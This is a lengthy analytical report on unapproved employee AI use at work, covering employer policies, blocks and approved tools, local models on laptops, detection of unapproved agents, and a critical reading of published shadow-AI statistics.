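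Some Australian organisations used their monitoring logs to find out which AI tools staff preferred. At one organisation, when the logs showed that staff preferred ChatGPT or Claude, people would tell them that Copilot could be set to use some of the same models. If that organisation had blocked ChatGPT and Claude, it would have lost the chance to learn what the approved tool lacked. A company that collects logs but never reads them would lose much less by blocking.

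Switching to a phone also takes less effort than it used to because, as one leader pointed out, employees can photograph the screen instead of retyping a document. This is still slower than copying and pasting, which presumably puts off some people, but a blocked employee with a deadline can photograph a three-page letter in under a minute.

### Employer policy and chatbot use in Denmark

Large surveys from Denmark come closer to showing what happens when employers support AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Statistics Denmark to survey people in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially relevant, including software development, law, teaching and office work. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 workers and received about 25,000 complete responses. They linked the responses to government registers of jobs and earnings so they could compare people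 of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation.

To check whether keen users were more likely to respond, the researchers randomly varied the prize in a draw from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes persuaded more people to take part, but the answers didn't differ systematically by prize size.

About 43% of the workers said their employer encouraged the use of chatbots, another 21% said it allowed them, and about 6% said it prohibited them. The rest said their employer had no policy or that they didn't know. These are shares of workers, so a large employer counts for more than a small one.

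Humlum and Vestergaard then estimated how chatbot use varied with three kinds of support: encouragement, a company chatbot and training.

| What the employer did | Workers who had ever used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 41% |
| Company chatbot only | 57% |
| Training only | 69% |
| Encouragement only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily use was 7% with no support and 28% with all three kinds. These percentages have probably risen since 2024, but the differences between the rows are more relevant here.

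Of the individual measures, the company chatbot had the weakest association with AI use, and by itself it was associated with almost no increase in daily use. The estimates imply that use is nearly 90% with encouragement and training but no company chatbot, and only a few points higher with the chatbot added. Telling people clearly that they may use AI, and showing them how, therefore seems to matter at least as much as buying licences. But where the employer offers no tool, encouraged workers have to use a public one, and the survey doesn't show whether their employers approved of their accounts.

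### Why the Danish figures are associations

Humlum and Vestergaard call these comparisons descriptive, because employers chose their own policies. A company may encourage chatbots because its work suits them, and its staff would then have used them more anyway. Or staff may start using chatbots first and then persuade management to endorse them.

Companies that encouraged chatbots tended to be a little younger and more productive, but adjusting for this and for workers' tasks hardly changed the result. Chatbot users might also be more likely to notice that their employer encourages chatbot use, so Humlum and Vestergaard repeated the analysis using colleagues' answers about the employer instead of the worker's own. The association between encouragement and use was about twice as strong, which makes it unlikely that the pattern comes only from users paying more attention to policy. It could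 still partly reflect whole teams taking up chatbots before their employer approved.

Even if support causes people to use chatbots more, they may not use unapproved ones less. Suppose two companies have 100 employees each. The first has approved no AI tools, and 41 of its staff use private accounts. The second offers a chatbot, encourages staff to use it and trains them, and 93 of them use AI. The second company has less shadow AI than the first if 30 of those 93 also use a private account for some of their work, but more if 50 do.

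The survey can't show which of these is closer to the truth. It recorded which chatbots people used for work and how often, but not whether their employer had approved the account. It also recorded whether ChatGPT users had a paid subscription, but not who paid for it. In workplaces with a standard company chatbot, 30% of workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with 24% in workplaces without a company chatbot. That could mean that company chatbots don't displace private accounts, or only that many company chatbots are versions of ChatGPT.

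The group behind the 41% includes people whose employers allowed chatbots without encouraging them, people with no policy to follow and people working under a ban. Some of them were using AI with full permission, so the figure doesn't measure shadow AI either.

Chatbot use under a ban is more informative, since nearly all of it must be unsanctioned. An earlier analysis of the same survey found that workers under a ban used chatbots at roughly a third of the usual rate. About 60% of all respondents had used a chatbot at work, which suggests that around one in five of those under a ban had done so. Some of them may have used one before the ban began, and other workers may have kept quiet about their use. In a global survey that Canale and Soulis cite, 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI.

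This figure supports both sides. A substantial minority of workers under a ban had used chatbots, though some may have done so before the ban. But the question covered all use for work, on any device, and use was far lower with a ban than without one. If bans merely moved people to their phones, total use would be about the same. Employers may, however, impose bans where staff are less interested to begin with. Humlum and Vestergaard mention that outright bans persist in some occupations that handle sensitive data, such as financial advice, or that depend on factual accuracy, such as law.

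A study that followed one company over time would be more convincing. Researchers could measure use of private accounts on every device, introduce an approved tool or a block in some departments before others, and measure again. Neither the Danish surveys nor the Australian interviews did this. Humlum and Vestergaard cite an experiment that offered Microsoft Copilot to randomly chosen workers, where uptake depended heavily on the company they worked for. But high uptake of an approved tool wouldn't show whether those workers had stopped using their private accounts.

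### The reply from those who restrict

People who favour restrictions can accept most of this account of motives and still object to putting tools first. Their best argument concerns data that must not leave the organisation at all. The insurer's analyst may have an excellent reason to summarise a claimant's medical file, and the insurer may have been slow to give her a suitable tool. But neither fact helps the claimant if the file goes to a private account, and an approved tool introduced three months later can't retrieve the file.

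A block can be useful without stopping everyone. Some people open a public chatbot out of habit. If a block page sends them to the company's own tool, many will presumably use that, and others will decide that the task isn't worth the trouble. The low rate of use under Danish bans is consistent with this but can't prove it. A determined employee will get around the block by using a phone, but fewer documents will leave the company by accident or for convenience.

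Even organisations that dislike blocking do some of it. All 27 Australian organisations blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service, following government advice. Several also used milder measures, such as showing a warning page about sensitive data or turning off risky features like agents while leaving the rest of a tool available. Others blocked public chatbots only once staff had an approved alternative. One leader whose staff did not yet have one said "we'll probably block it after we've given them a corporate-sanctioned version".

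Providing approved tools before restricting others makes sense if employees will otherwise look for a way round the block. It also fits the idea of a compliance budget, because staff need less effort to follow a rule when a good alternative is available. The same reasoning suggests keeping the block narrow. A rule against ever putting medical files into a public chatbot is much easier for an analyst to follow than a ban on all AI, and she can see the reason for it.

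Putting approved tools first has a drawback, because the company has to accept a period of uncontrolled use that varies widely in length. An insurer that can turn on an approved chatbot next week risks little by waiting until then to block the public ones. At a water company that has to include the cost in a four-year regulatory plan, staff could be uploading engineering drawings to public chatbots for years.

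## The case for control on the device, and what changes when models run locally

Gateways and approved tools cover requests that an employee's laptop sends to a provider's servers. But some AI use happens entirely on the laptop, and a laptop at home can send requests over a connection the company doesn't run. People who favor control on the device argue that it is the only place where an employer can observe both kinds of use.

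A proxy can't distinguish an approved application from an employee's own script when both call the same provider, as Canale and Soulis point out, but software on the laptop can. Encrypted Client Hello, a new part of the TLS standard, also limits proxies by hiding the site name they can otherwise read without decrypting traffic, although the server's address may still reveal the site.

At least one gateway vendor accepts part of this argument. Maxim AI's *Shadow AI* promotes the company's gateway, Bifrost, but concedes that a gateway alone governs only the traffic routed to it. Maxim AI therefore also offers Bifrost Edge, a laptop program that redirects requests from desktop apps, browsers and coding tools to the gateway. Administrators can install it remotely on every company machine, block particular apps and list the MCP servers that employees have set up. Edge was still in early (alpha)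 testing, and Maxim AI gives no measurements of how much traffic it catches.

Edge extends the gateway's coverage, so it helps mainly with requests that were going to a provider anyway. Maxim AI says the software removes sensitive content before a prompt leaves the machine. But some of the filters it supports, such as Google Model Armor and Azure Content Safety, are cloud services, which must receive a prompt to check it. If the model runs on the laptop, using one of these filters could make privacy worse, because it would send out text that would otherwise stay on the machine.

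### How a model runs on a laptop

A language model consists largely of weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. To use them, an employee also needs a runtime, such as Ollama or LM Studio, which is a program that loads the weights into memory and computes the answers. The runtime may have its own chat window, and it can usually take requests from other programs on the laptop, much as a provider's API would. The prompt then passes between programs on the laptop, and no network equipment handles it.

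Setting up a local model no longer takes much skill. In *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI*, Hunt (2026) reports doing it in about five minutes on a Windows laptop.

The main hardware requirement is memory, since the weights have to fit in it:

memory for the weights (in bytes) ≈ number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Qwen3.8 27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, has 27 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they would take up 54 GB. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, used a 17 GB version, or about five bits per weight. This compression, called quantisation, stores each weight less precisely and can make the model's answers worse. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, so a laptop with 16 GB of memory is too small for this version and one with 32 GB would have little to spare.

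Willison ran the model on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory and on a small desktop computer built for AI. At the default settings, one simple drawing took 21 minutes because the model first produced more than 22,000 tokens of reasoning.

Newer designs are faster because they use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released on 4 December 2026, uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion. All 35 billion still have to be available, which takes 18 GB of memory according to 凤凰网's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report. Edge0 (2026), which develops models for personal computers, reports running a model with 145 billion weights on a laptop with peak memory use of 29 GB. That is 1.6 bits per weight, so the software must either compress the model drastically or keep much of it outside main memory.

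Computer makers now sell laptops designed to run AI models locally. Ackerman (2026), in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, writes that the best versions have 128 GB of memory, which is expensive. A claims department is unlikely to have many of these laptops, though developers at the same company might.

### What laptop models can do

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines results in office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. Qwen3.8 27B scored 20, against a median of 11 for open-weight models of similar size (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*). Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 25, the highest for any model with fewer than 150 billion weights, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which isn't the company's strongest model, scored 28.

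Scores from older versions of the index can mislead. Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) put the model level with GPT-5.6 Luna in August, but on an earlier version whose tests were evidently easier. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) also used an earlier version. It calculates that the score of the best model a 128 GB MacBook Pro could run rose from 10 to 47 between May 2024 and May 2026, and concludes that intelligence doubled every 10.7 months. The scale doesn't support that conclusion, since a score of 40 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 20. But the score rose while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same, so employers shouldn't assume that machines that can run only weak models now will still be limited to them next year.

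The individual test results are more useful to an employer than the index. Qwen3.8 27B scored 48% on automating work across office software, 16% on reasoning about professional documents and 6% on difficult command-line tasks. On a test of factual knowledge, it got 17% right. When it didn't get the answer right, it gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer about 29% of the time. The claims analyst could probably get a decent draft letter from such a model, but she would have to check every fact in it.

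She might also get less than these figures suggest, because they come from the highest reasoning setting, which is slow even on Alibaba's servers. The model's index score falls to 16 at the low setting and to 10 without reasoning. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes using earlier Qwen models in a small software business. They did enough useful work to pay for an expensive graphics card within two or three months, but Ellis couldn't trust them unsupervised because they sometimes got stuck in loops or made things up, most often when compressed to fit consumer hardware.

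The research organisation Epoch AI earlier estimated that models which fit on one high-end gaming graphics card matched the best models of six to twelve months before, and warned that the gap in real use might be longer. It reports a shorter gap of four months in 2026, but for open-weight models of any size. One of these, GLM-5.2, has 753 billion weights and would need about 375 GB of memory even at four bits each. An employee therefore still has good reason to prefer a provider's model for demanding work. A local model is most attractive when the data is sensitive or the company has blocked everything else.

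### AI that comes with the laptop

Employees don't always have to install anything to run a model locally. Since 2024, Apple has included a small language model with its operating systems on recent machines. The model can rewrite and summarise text on the device, and Apple's software sends harder requests to Apple's servers. Google's Chrome browser can download a small model, Gemini Nano, and since mid-2025 web pages have been able to use it to produce summaries. On some Windows laptops, Microsoft's Recall feature saves pictures of the screen and makes them searchable on the device. Recall is off by default on company-managed machines.

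An employee may not be able to tell from the menu alone whether a "summarise" command runs on the laptop or on a server. A rule such as "use only local AI for medical files" is therefore hard to follow unless the employer has checked each feature and turned off those that send data off the device.

Extensions add more AI to programs that the employer already allows. Akamai, which sells network security, lists unnoticed browser and coding-tool extensions among its five main AI risks for 2026. A web page can also supply a model. *不用GPU，LLM.OS讓20億參數AI模型可直接在瀏覽器執行* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, describes a page that runs a model with 2 billion weights in a browser tab, using the laptop's ordinary processor. A model that small is far weaker than those above, but the example shows that a local model may look little like installed software.

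### What a gateway can still record

Suppose the analyst downloads Qwen4 at the office and asks it to summarise a claimant's medical file. If the laptop sends its web traffic through the company's proxy, the proxy can record some of this activity.

| Event | What the proxy can record |
|---|---|
| She downloads the runtime and the model | The site and the size of the download |
| The runtime checks for an update | The connection |
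| The model searches the web for a drug named in the file | The connection, and the search terms if the proxy decrypts them |
| She types a prompt and reads the answer | Nothing |
| An agent reads, changes or deletes a file on the laptop | Nothing |

The download may be the only sign of local use, and it doesn't show whether an employee tried the model once or used it every day for a year. Netskope, which sells network controls, found in 2025 that users at 67% of organisations downloaded material from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that 33% of organisations used Ollama. Neither figure measures how many employees run models without permission. One user is enough for an organisation to count towards the 67%, and the Ollama figure appears to include projects that employers had approved.

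If the model puts the claimant's name and diagnosis into its web search terms, the search company receives them even though the prompt stayed on the laptop. An installed runtime doesn't guarantee that the model is local, since Ollama also offers models that run on servers. An employer that allows local models for confidential work therefore has to control web search and hosted models as well.

### Which risks remain

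Once those two routes are closed, no outside provider receives the prompt, so local use removes the risk that most gateways exist to reduce. An insurer worried only about disclosure should prefer the analyst's local model to a public chatbot. Reading the analyst's local prompts would do little more to protect the claimant.

Most of the other risks resemble problems that employers already manage. A runtime is software, so someone has to keep it up to date and check where it came from. The employer would want it in the software inventory for the same reasons it lists a PDF reader there. Licences can matter too, because some developers allow only research use. Qwen's page for Qwen4-35B-A3B lists an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, so an insurer could approve that model quickly.

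Poor answers are a more serious concern, since models that run on a laptop are weaker than the best hosted ones. The analyst can fix a clumsy draft letter in a few minutes, but a summary that omits a pre-existing condition could change the outcome of a claim. Controlling the device would prevent this only by stopping her from using the model at all. A better safeguard is to require her to check the summary against the file, which also addresses errors by approved models.

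A local model also leaves the employer with no gateway log of how staff used it. If a claimant disputes a decision, the insurer may have to explain, without that record, how its staff reached it. The analyst can note in the claim file that she used AI and what she checked, though the note, like much else in the file, relies on her honesty.

Agents are the employer's strongest reason for control on the device, because they can act on files and company systems with the employee's permissions. An agent that deletes the wrong folder does the same damage whether its model runs on the laptop or in a data centre. Computer Weekly reports that Netskope has warned that employees who build with local tools are giving those tools access to company data stores. An employer that wanted to limit its monitoring could reasonably leave local chat unmonitored and focus on which agents run and what they can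 access.

### Finding unapproved agents

Canale and Soulis argue that agents also make the problem grow, because they leave scripts, scheduled jobs and MCP servers behind them, and some of these are agents too. They describe the growth with a simple model. If *X* is the number of unapproved items in a given month, the number in the next month is:

*X*(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) *X* + ρ*A*

Here δ is the share of items that the company removes or that people abandon each month, φ is the share of items that are agents, and σ is the number of new items each of these agents creates in a month. *A* is the number of employees who use unapproved agents, and ρ is the number of items each of those employees creates.

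The outcome depends on whether σφ is larger than δ. Suppose σφ is 10% and δ is 5%. Even if no employee creates anything new, the existing stock grows by 5% a month and doubles in a little over 14 months. If the company raises δ to 15%, the stock levels off instead. If every employee uses such agents and creates one item every two months, it settles at ten items per employee. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, so the model gives a reason to look for agents but can't be used to predict how many there will be.

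To look for them, they divide what runs on company laptops into nine classes.

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, OpenAI Codex CLI |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor, Windsurf |
| AI extensions for other code editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline |
| Runtimes for local models | Ollama, LM Studio |
| Browsers and extensions with agents | Perplexity Comet |
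| Frameworks for building agents | CrewAI, Claude Agent SDK |
| Home-made agents | A short script that calls a model and runs commands |
| Supporting infrastructure | MCP servers, automated browsers |

An agent can leave evidence in six places: the program's identity, its behaviour while running, its network connections, its installation records, its settings and the history Windows keeps of past use. On one author's laptop, Claude Code left evidence in all six. A home-made script that did much the same job left only two pieces of evidence, a connection to a model provider and the command shell it used to run commands.

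Those two pieces alone can't identify an agent. An ordinary script may connect to a software package website and then run commands in the same pattern. Canale and Soulis call such a program the agent's "behavioural twin". A detector that looks only at the pattern has to flag both programs or miss both. Their open-source tool, Agent Detector, therefore first uses a catalogue of tools and services to try to establish that a program is communicating with a model, and then checks whether it is also running commands. It scans once an hour and doesn't read prompts or the contents of files. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the employee a notice that she has to acknowledge, but it doesn't block anything.

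### How well detection worked

The test used 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless programs on one Windows laptop. The agents ran harmless commands and connected to real services with invalid keys, so no model ever answered. The harmless programs included three that behaved like the agents and five common developer jobs, such as downloading and building software. Canale and Soulis ran the test five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times with an administrator's. They counted an agent as found if the detector caught it in most of the runs.

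| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Known product names only | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour only, scripts and similar programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour only, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector, ordinary user | 12 | 0 |
| Agent Detector, administrator | 11 | 0 |

The list of product names could not detect any of the synthetic agents, because none of them was a product. The behaviour rules flagged all three twins and a routine software installation, a false-alarm rate of 44%. On a developer's laptop, such rules would interrupt legitimate work throughout the day.

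Agent Detector also found the test's stand-in for a local model in every run, while both behaviour rules missed it because it made no outside connection. This directly supports control on the device, though the stand-in only imitated a model server, and the tool recognises local models by a limited set of familiar signs.

The perfect score with ordinary rights is weaker evidence than it looks. Canale and Soulis had corrected the tool after earlier versions failed some of the same tests, so those cases no longer show how it handles something new. The tool detected two of the 12 agents in only three out of five runs. It raised no false alarms on nine programs, but that result is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about a third.

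Each scan also took place within seconds of the agent starting, when detection is easiest. In a separate experiment, the researchers scanned one intermittent agent 40 times at random moments and found it 15 times, or 38%. If an employee ran such an agent all day, at least one of eight hourly scans would find it about 98% of the time, assuming the scans were independent. But an agent that runs for a few seconds will usually finish between scans.

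Some providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, which makes connections to them harder to identify. The researchers kept 12 such connections open for six minutes, and within five minutes the tool could no longer recognise any of them. The tool also failed to detect an agent that used a relay outside the tool's catalogue, although it caught another whose settings openly listed an uncatalogued relay as the route to its model. A finding could give an employer a reason to talk to someone, but a clean scan doesn't show that a laptop has no agents.

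The test can't show how many agents a real workforce runs or how often the tool would interrupt people by mistake, so Canale and Soulis propose a trial on company laptops with notices switched off. They compare their tool with Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint, which also finds local agents, including Ollama and Claude Desktop. But Defender works from a list of named products and doesn't tell employees about the scan.

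Employers may be legally required to tell employees about the monitoring. French law requires an employer to inform staff before using a monitoring device to collect personal information about them, and companies with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council. Even if no prompts are collected, hourly findings build up a timeline of when someone works with an agent. But Agent Detector repeats its notice after every scan while the agent is present, so a busy employee may soon click through it without reading.

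### Allowlists and managed browsers

An employer that wants to prevent use, rather than detect it afterwards, can install an application allowlist. The laptop then runs only the programs on the list. Administrators usually identify these programs by the publisher's digital signature or a fingerprint of the file. Unlike a gateway, an allowlist can stop LM Studio from starting if it isn't on the list, even at home with the network off.

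Allowlists suit some jobs much better than others. The claims analyst may use the same dozen programs for years, so a strict list would rarely get in her way. A developer builds new programs every day and needs general tools such as Python, which can run a home-made agent as easily as an approved script. The people most likely to build agents are therefore the hardest to cover with an allowlist. An allowlist also doesn't control AI features inside an approved program.

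A managed browser fills part of that gap. The employer can centrally require a company account, restrict extensions and turn off built-in AI features. Some managed browsers can also check text as an employee pastes it into a web page, before it is encrypted, so the employer doesn't have to decrypt the traffic at a proxy. These controls apply only inside that browser, so the employer also needs an allowlist that keeps other browsers off the laptop.

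### Devices the employer doesn't manage

All of these controls depend on the right to install software or change settings, which an employer normally lacks on an employee's own laptop. Canale and Soulis exclude unmanaged personal devices from their study, and Microsoft's reporting of local agents works only on machines the company has enrolled.

The employer can still control what reaches a personal device. It can refuse access to company systems from unmanaged machines, as Okta does for its gateway. On phones, it can often manage the work apps without managing the whole device. It can then stop people copying text from company email into a personal app, though it can't stop them photographing a screen.

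None of the controls described so far work on a local model on a personal laptop. The company's proxy carries none of the traffic, no provider can check which account is in use, and the employer has no software on the machine. But the main loss of control happens earlier, when the analyst puts a claimant's file on her own computer. From then on, the insurer can't protect the file from theft or delete it when she leaves, even if she never uses a model on it. For unmanaged devices, the insurer can best protect the file at the point when someone tries to open or download it.

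## How much employee AI use happens outside company accounts

The case for any of these controls depends on how much employees currently use AI without the employer's oversight, but hardly anyone has measured this. One rare attempt is ZenML's report that about 80% of Wealthsimple's model traffic went through the gateway, but it covers only one company. Most published figures count something easier to observe, such as people who sign in to AI services with personal accounts.

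Four sources come closest to measuring how much employee AI use happens outside company accounts. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, and that 67% of users do so through non-corporate accounts. Netskope found that 47% of people who use generative AI at work use personal accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Personal LLM Accounts Drive Shadow AI Data Leak Risks*. IBM's 2026 study of data breaches puts security incidents involving shadow AI at 43%. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, found that 44% of employees admitted breaking their employer's rules on AI.

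Four of these five percentages are within four points of each other, but this is a coincidence, because they count different things.

| Source | Who was observed, and how | Period | What the percentage counts | What the publisher sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Employees on company devices, through contributors' monitoring data | 2025 | People who use AI, and people with non-corporate accounts | Network and security services |
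| Netskope | AI users at organisations that use its products, through their traffic | 2025 | People who use personal accounts | Network security |
| IBM | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach, through interviews | March 2025 to February 2026 | Organisations with a shadow AI incident | Security software and services |
| Melbourne and KPMG | Employees in 47 countries, through a questionnaire | Late 2024 to early 2025 | People who admit breaking a rule | Advice on adopting and governing AI (KPMG) |

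### What Verizon counted

Verizon doesn't name the source of its figures on AI use or say how many employees they cover. It gathers data from almost 100 contributors, and most of that data is about security incidents. The AI figures are part of its separate "non-incident data", which tends to have larger samples from fewer sources. Verizon's contributors include makers of browser and network security software, who can see AI use only where a customer has installed their products.

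The 45% refers to "regular users", which Verizon defines as people who open an AI service at least once every 15 days. An employee who asks a chatbot one question every two weeks therefore counts the same as a developer who runs a coding agent all day.

The 45% also includes approved use. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), like the full report, describes this group as regular users of AI "(authorized or not)". A claims analyst who regularly uses only her insurer's own chatbot, through her company account, is therefore part of the 45%. The summary at the top of Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), wrongly says that use of unapproved "shadow AI" tripled to 45%. Further down, the same press release describes this as a rise in frequent use of AI tools, which matches the report.

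Verdict repeated the mistake, reporting that the share of employees using shadow AI had jumped from 15% to 45% and that 67% of those users connected through non-corporate accounts. If that were right, a third of the people using unapproved AI would be using it through company accounts. That can happen, for example when someone signs up for an unapproved tool with a work email address, but such a strange result would need an explanation.

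The 67% figure is more useful for judging coverage because a personal account is outside the employer's contract and settings. But the type of account doesn't show whether the employer approved its use. Many of the Danish employers in Humlum and Vestergaard's survey allowed chatbots without supplying one, so some of their staff were presumably using personal accounts with permission. Verizon also doesn't say how it classifies people who use both kinds of account or use a chatbot without logging in.

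Verizon also measured unapproved use more directly, finding that at the average company more than 15% of users had installed an AI browser extension without authorisation. These extensions often collect what the user is viewing to give the model context, so they can pick up a page from an internal claims system even if the user never types a prompt.

Verizon also reports that shadow AI became the third most common non-malicious insider action in its DLP data, with its share up fourfold in a year. This share is based on alerts rather than people, so a few careless employees can account for much of it. Verizon notes elsewhere in the report that policy violations tend to be concentrated in a small group. Alerts can also increase because more companies have configured their DLP software to look for AI services.

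### Multiplying the two percentages

Multiplying 45% by 67% suggests that 30% of employees regularly use AI through non-corporate accounts, but only if the 67% is a share of the regular users who make up the 45%. Verizon describes the 67% as a share of "users", which could also include people who opened a chatbot only once.

Suppose the insurer has 1,000 employees, of whom 450 use AI regularly and 350 occasionally. If the 67% refers to the regular users, about 302 of them have non-corporate accounts. If it refers to all 800 people who have used AI, 536 have non-corporate accounts. The number of regular users among them could then be anywhere from 186, if all the occasional users have such accounts, to 450, if all the regular users do.

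| What the 67% is a share of | Regular users with non-corporate accounts | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| The 450 regular users | About 302 | 30% |
| All 800 users, if every occasional user has a non-corporate account | 186 | 19% |
| All 800 users, if every regular user has a non-corporate account | 450 | 45% |

So 30% is a reasonable guess, but the true figure could be well above or below it.

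Multiplying figures from different publishers is worse. Verizon's 45% times Netskope's 47% gives 21%, but the two publishers studied different sets of companies and defined a user differently, so the result doesn't describe the employees of either set. Multiplying by IBM's 43% would make even less sense, because that figure is a share of organisations.

### A smaller share of a larger group

Netskope's figure of 47% was down from 78% a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine interprets the drop as a sign that data governance policies are starting to curb shadow AI. That may be right, but Netskope also reports that the number of people using generative AI in the average organisation tripled over the same period.

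An organisation with 100 AI users in the first year would have had 78 on personal accounts. A year later, it would have had 300 AI users, with 141 (47%) on personal accounts. The share fell by 31 percentage points, but the number rose by about 80%. This calculation is rough because the tripling is an average across organisations, and the typical organisation's share may have changed by a different amount. Still, the number on personal accounts would have fallen only if the total number of AI users had grown by less than two-thirds.

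In Verizon's figures, too, the share of users on non-corporate accounts fell, from 72% to 67%, while regular use tripled. If both percentages refer to regular users, the number with non-corporate accounts rose from 108 to 302 in every 1,000 employees. Verizon warns that its contributors change from year to year, which could account for some of the rise, but users also tripled in Netskope's separate data.

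An employer who wants to know whether its policy is working needs both the number of employees who use personal AI accounts and their share of all employees who use AI. The share may be falling because new users are starting with company accounts, while the people who already had personal accounts keep using them.

Neither figure shows how much AI use takes place in personal accounts, because some of the people in Netskope's 47% also use company ones. In an organisation with 100 AI users who each send the same number of prompts, company accounts carry 53% of the prompts if the 47 people with personal accounts use nothing else. If all 47 also have company accounts and send only one prompt in ten through personal accounts, company accounts carry about 95%. Netskope's figure would be 47% in both cases, even though coverage is poor in the first and good in the second.

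Even the second case could be risky, because people may choose the personal account for the prompts they don't want their employer to see.

### What IBM's 43% is a share of

IBM's press release (2026) doesn't mention the 43% figure, and writers who took it from the full study describe it as a percentage of different things. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports it as a share of security incidents, while Forkast says shadow AI accounted for 43% of all security breaches. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells data security software, treats it as a share of breached organisations. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) similarly describes it as 43% of the sample.

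The 43% is almost certainly a share of organisations. Three of the four writers compare it with 20% a year earlier, and IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) states that the 20% is a share of the organisations studied. The researchers interviewed people about the breaches at these organisations and didn't count every security incident there. If so, about 259 of the 602 organisations in the 2026 study had a shadow AI incident, compared with about 120 of 600 in the previous study.

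According to ComplexDiscovery, 49% of the shadow AI incidents led to data loss or compromise, so the 43% is also not the share of organisations that leaked data through an unapproved tool. The 2025 figure was for organisations that said they had suffered a breach because of shadow AI, which sounds narrower than having had an incident that involved it. Some of the apparent doubling could come from this difference in wording.

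More importantly, every organisation in both studies had suffered a data breach. A company with unusually high shadow AI use may be more likely to suffer a breach, and a company that has just had one will search its records and find AI use it would otherwise have missed. Both effects would make shadow AI incidents more common in IBM's sample than among companies in general. The study can't show by how much because it has no comparison group of companies without a breach.

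Other features of the study could lower the figure. Only 29% of the organisations regularly audited for unsanctioned AI, so many of the others could have had incidents without knowing. The researchers also judge that their sample leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes. The sample contains different organisations each year.

It is unclear what the respondents counted as shadow AI. ComplexDiscovery reports that 35% of the organisations had no AI governance policy and another 33% were still writing one. If a company has never decided which AI tools its staff may use, its respondent has to decide which uses were unapproved, so two companies with identical habits could give different answers.

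IBM's cost figures have the same weakness. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches in the study. Shadow AI may make breaches worse, or it may be more common at large companies, where breaches cost more, so I would not use the gap to estimate what a gateway might save.

### Admitted rule-breaking

The Melbourne and KPMG survey can capture AI use that no monitoring software records, because employees can report what they do on their phones at home. But the 44% figure covers any breach of an employer's AI rules, whether or not it bypasses the gateway. It includes both an analyst who pastes a medical file into a private account and one who uses the approved chatbot, possibly through the gateway, for a task the policy excludes.

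At companies with no AI policy, the survey would also miss the use that worries security teams. An employee there could send confidential letters to a personal AI account every day and truthfully answer that she has broken no rule.

People tend to under-report behaviour that could get them into trouble, even in an anonymous questionnaire, and employees who hide their AI use at work may be just as guarded with researchers. The 44% figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high as a measure of rule-breaking, but it could be wrong in either direction as a measure of personal-account use.

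### What monitoring misses

Monitoring data don't depend on employees reporting their AI use honestly, but they miss use on unmonitored devices. Verizon counts AI use on company devices, and Netskope counts traffic that its products can detect. Neither includes an analyst who photographs a letter with her own phone and gives it to an AI model. Almost all such use goes through personal accounts, so the data understate the share of people who use personal accounts.

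An error in the opposite direction is to count personal use as shadow AI, which means unapproved use for work. An employee may use a personal account on her work laptop to plan a holiday or help her daughter with homework, and software that records only the site and the type of account can't distinguish this from work. Some of the people in the 67% and the 47% may therefore never have put company data into a personal account.

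Matching laptop traffic against a list of AI websites also misses most use of AI features inside approved software, such as the "summarise" button in a customer-file system.

The companies in the data are also unusual because they chose to buy monitoring software. They may be quicker than others to provide company accounts, or they may have bought the software because they already had a problem. It's hard to say which matters more.

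Verizon and Netskope provide good evidence that personal accounts were common on monitored work devices in 2025, used by roughly half to two-thirds of AI users, but much weaker evidence about how much company data went into those accounts. The most recent data in all four sources are from February 2026, which is old for a subject that changes this quickly.

### Tenant restriction

Employers can block the use of personal accounts on managed laptops through *tenant restriction*. A tenant is one customer's separate area within a shared online service, such as the insurer's ChatGPT workspace. As described earlier, the web proxy adds a list of permitted workspaces to each request, and the provider refuses accounts from any other workspace.

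This divides the work sensibly. The provider knows who owns an account, which is hard to determine at the proxy. The proxy can label a request as coming from an insurance company's laptop, since the provider normally has no way to tell.

The method is older than chatbots. Google and Microsoft introduced versions of it to keep personal accounts for their online office software off company networks. OpenAI and Anthropic support it. If a provider doesn't, the employer can only allow or block the whole site. Canale and Soulis's list of 184 entries gives an idea of how many AI services an employer might have to decide about.

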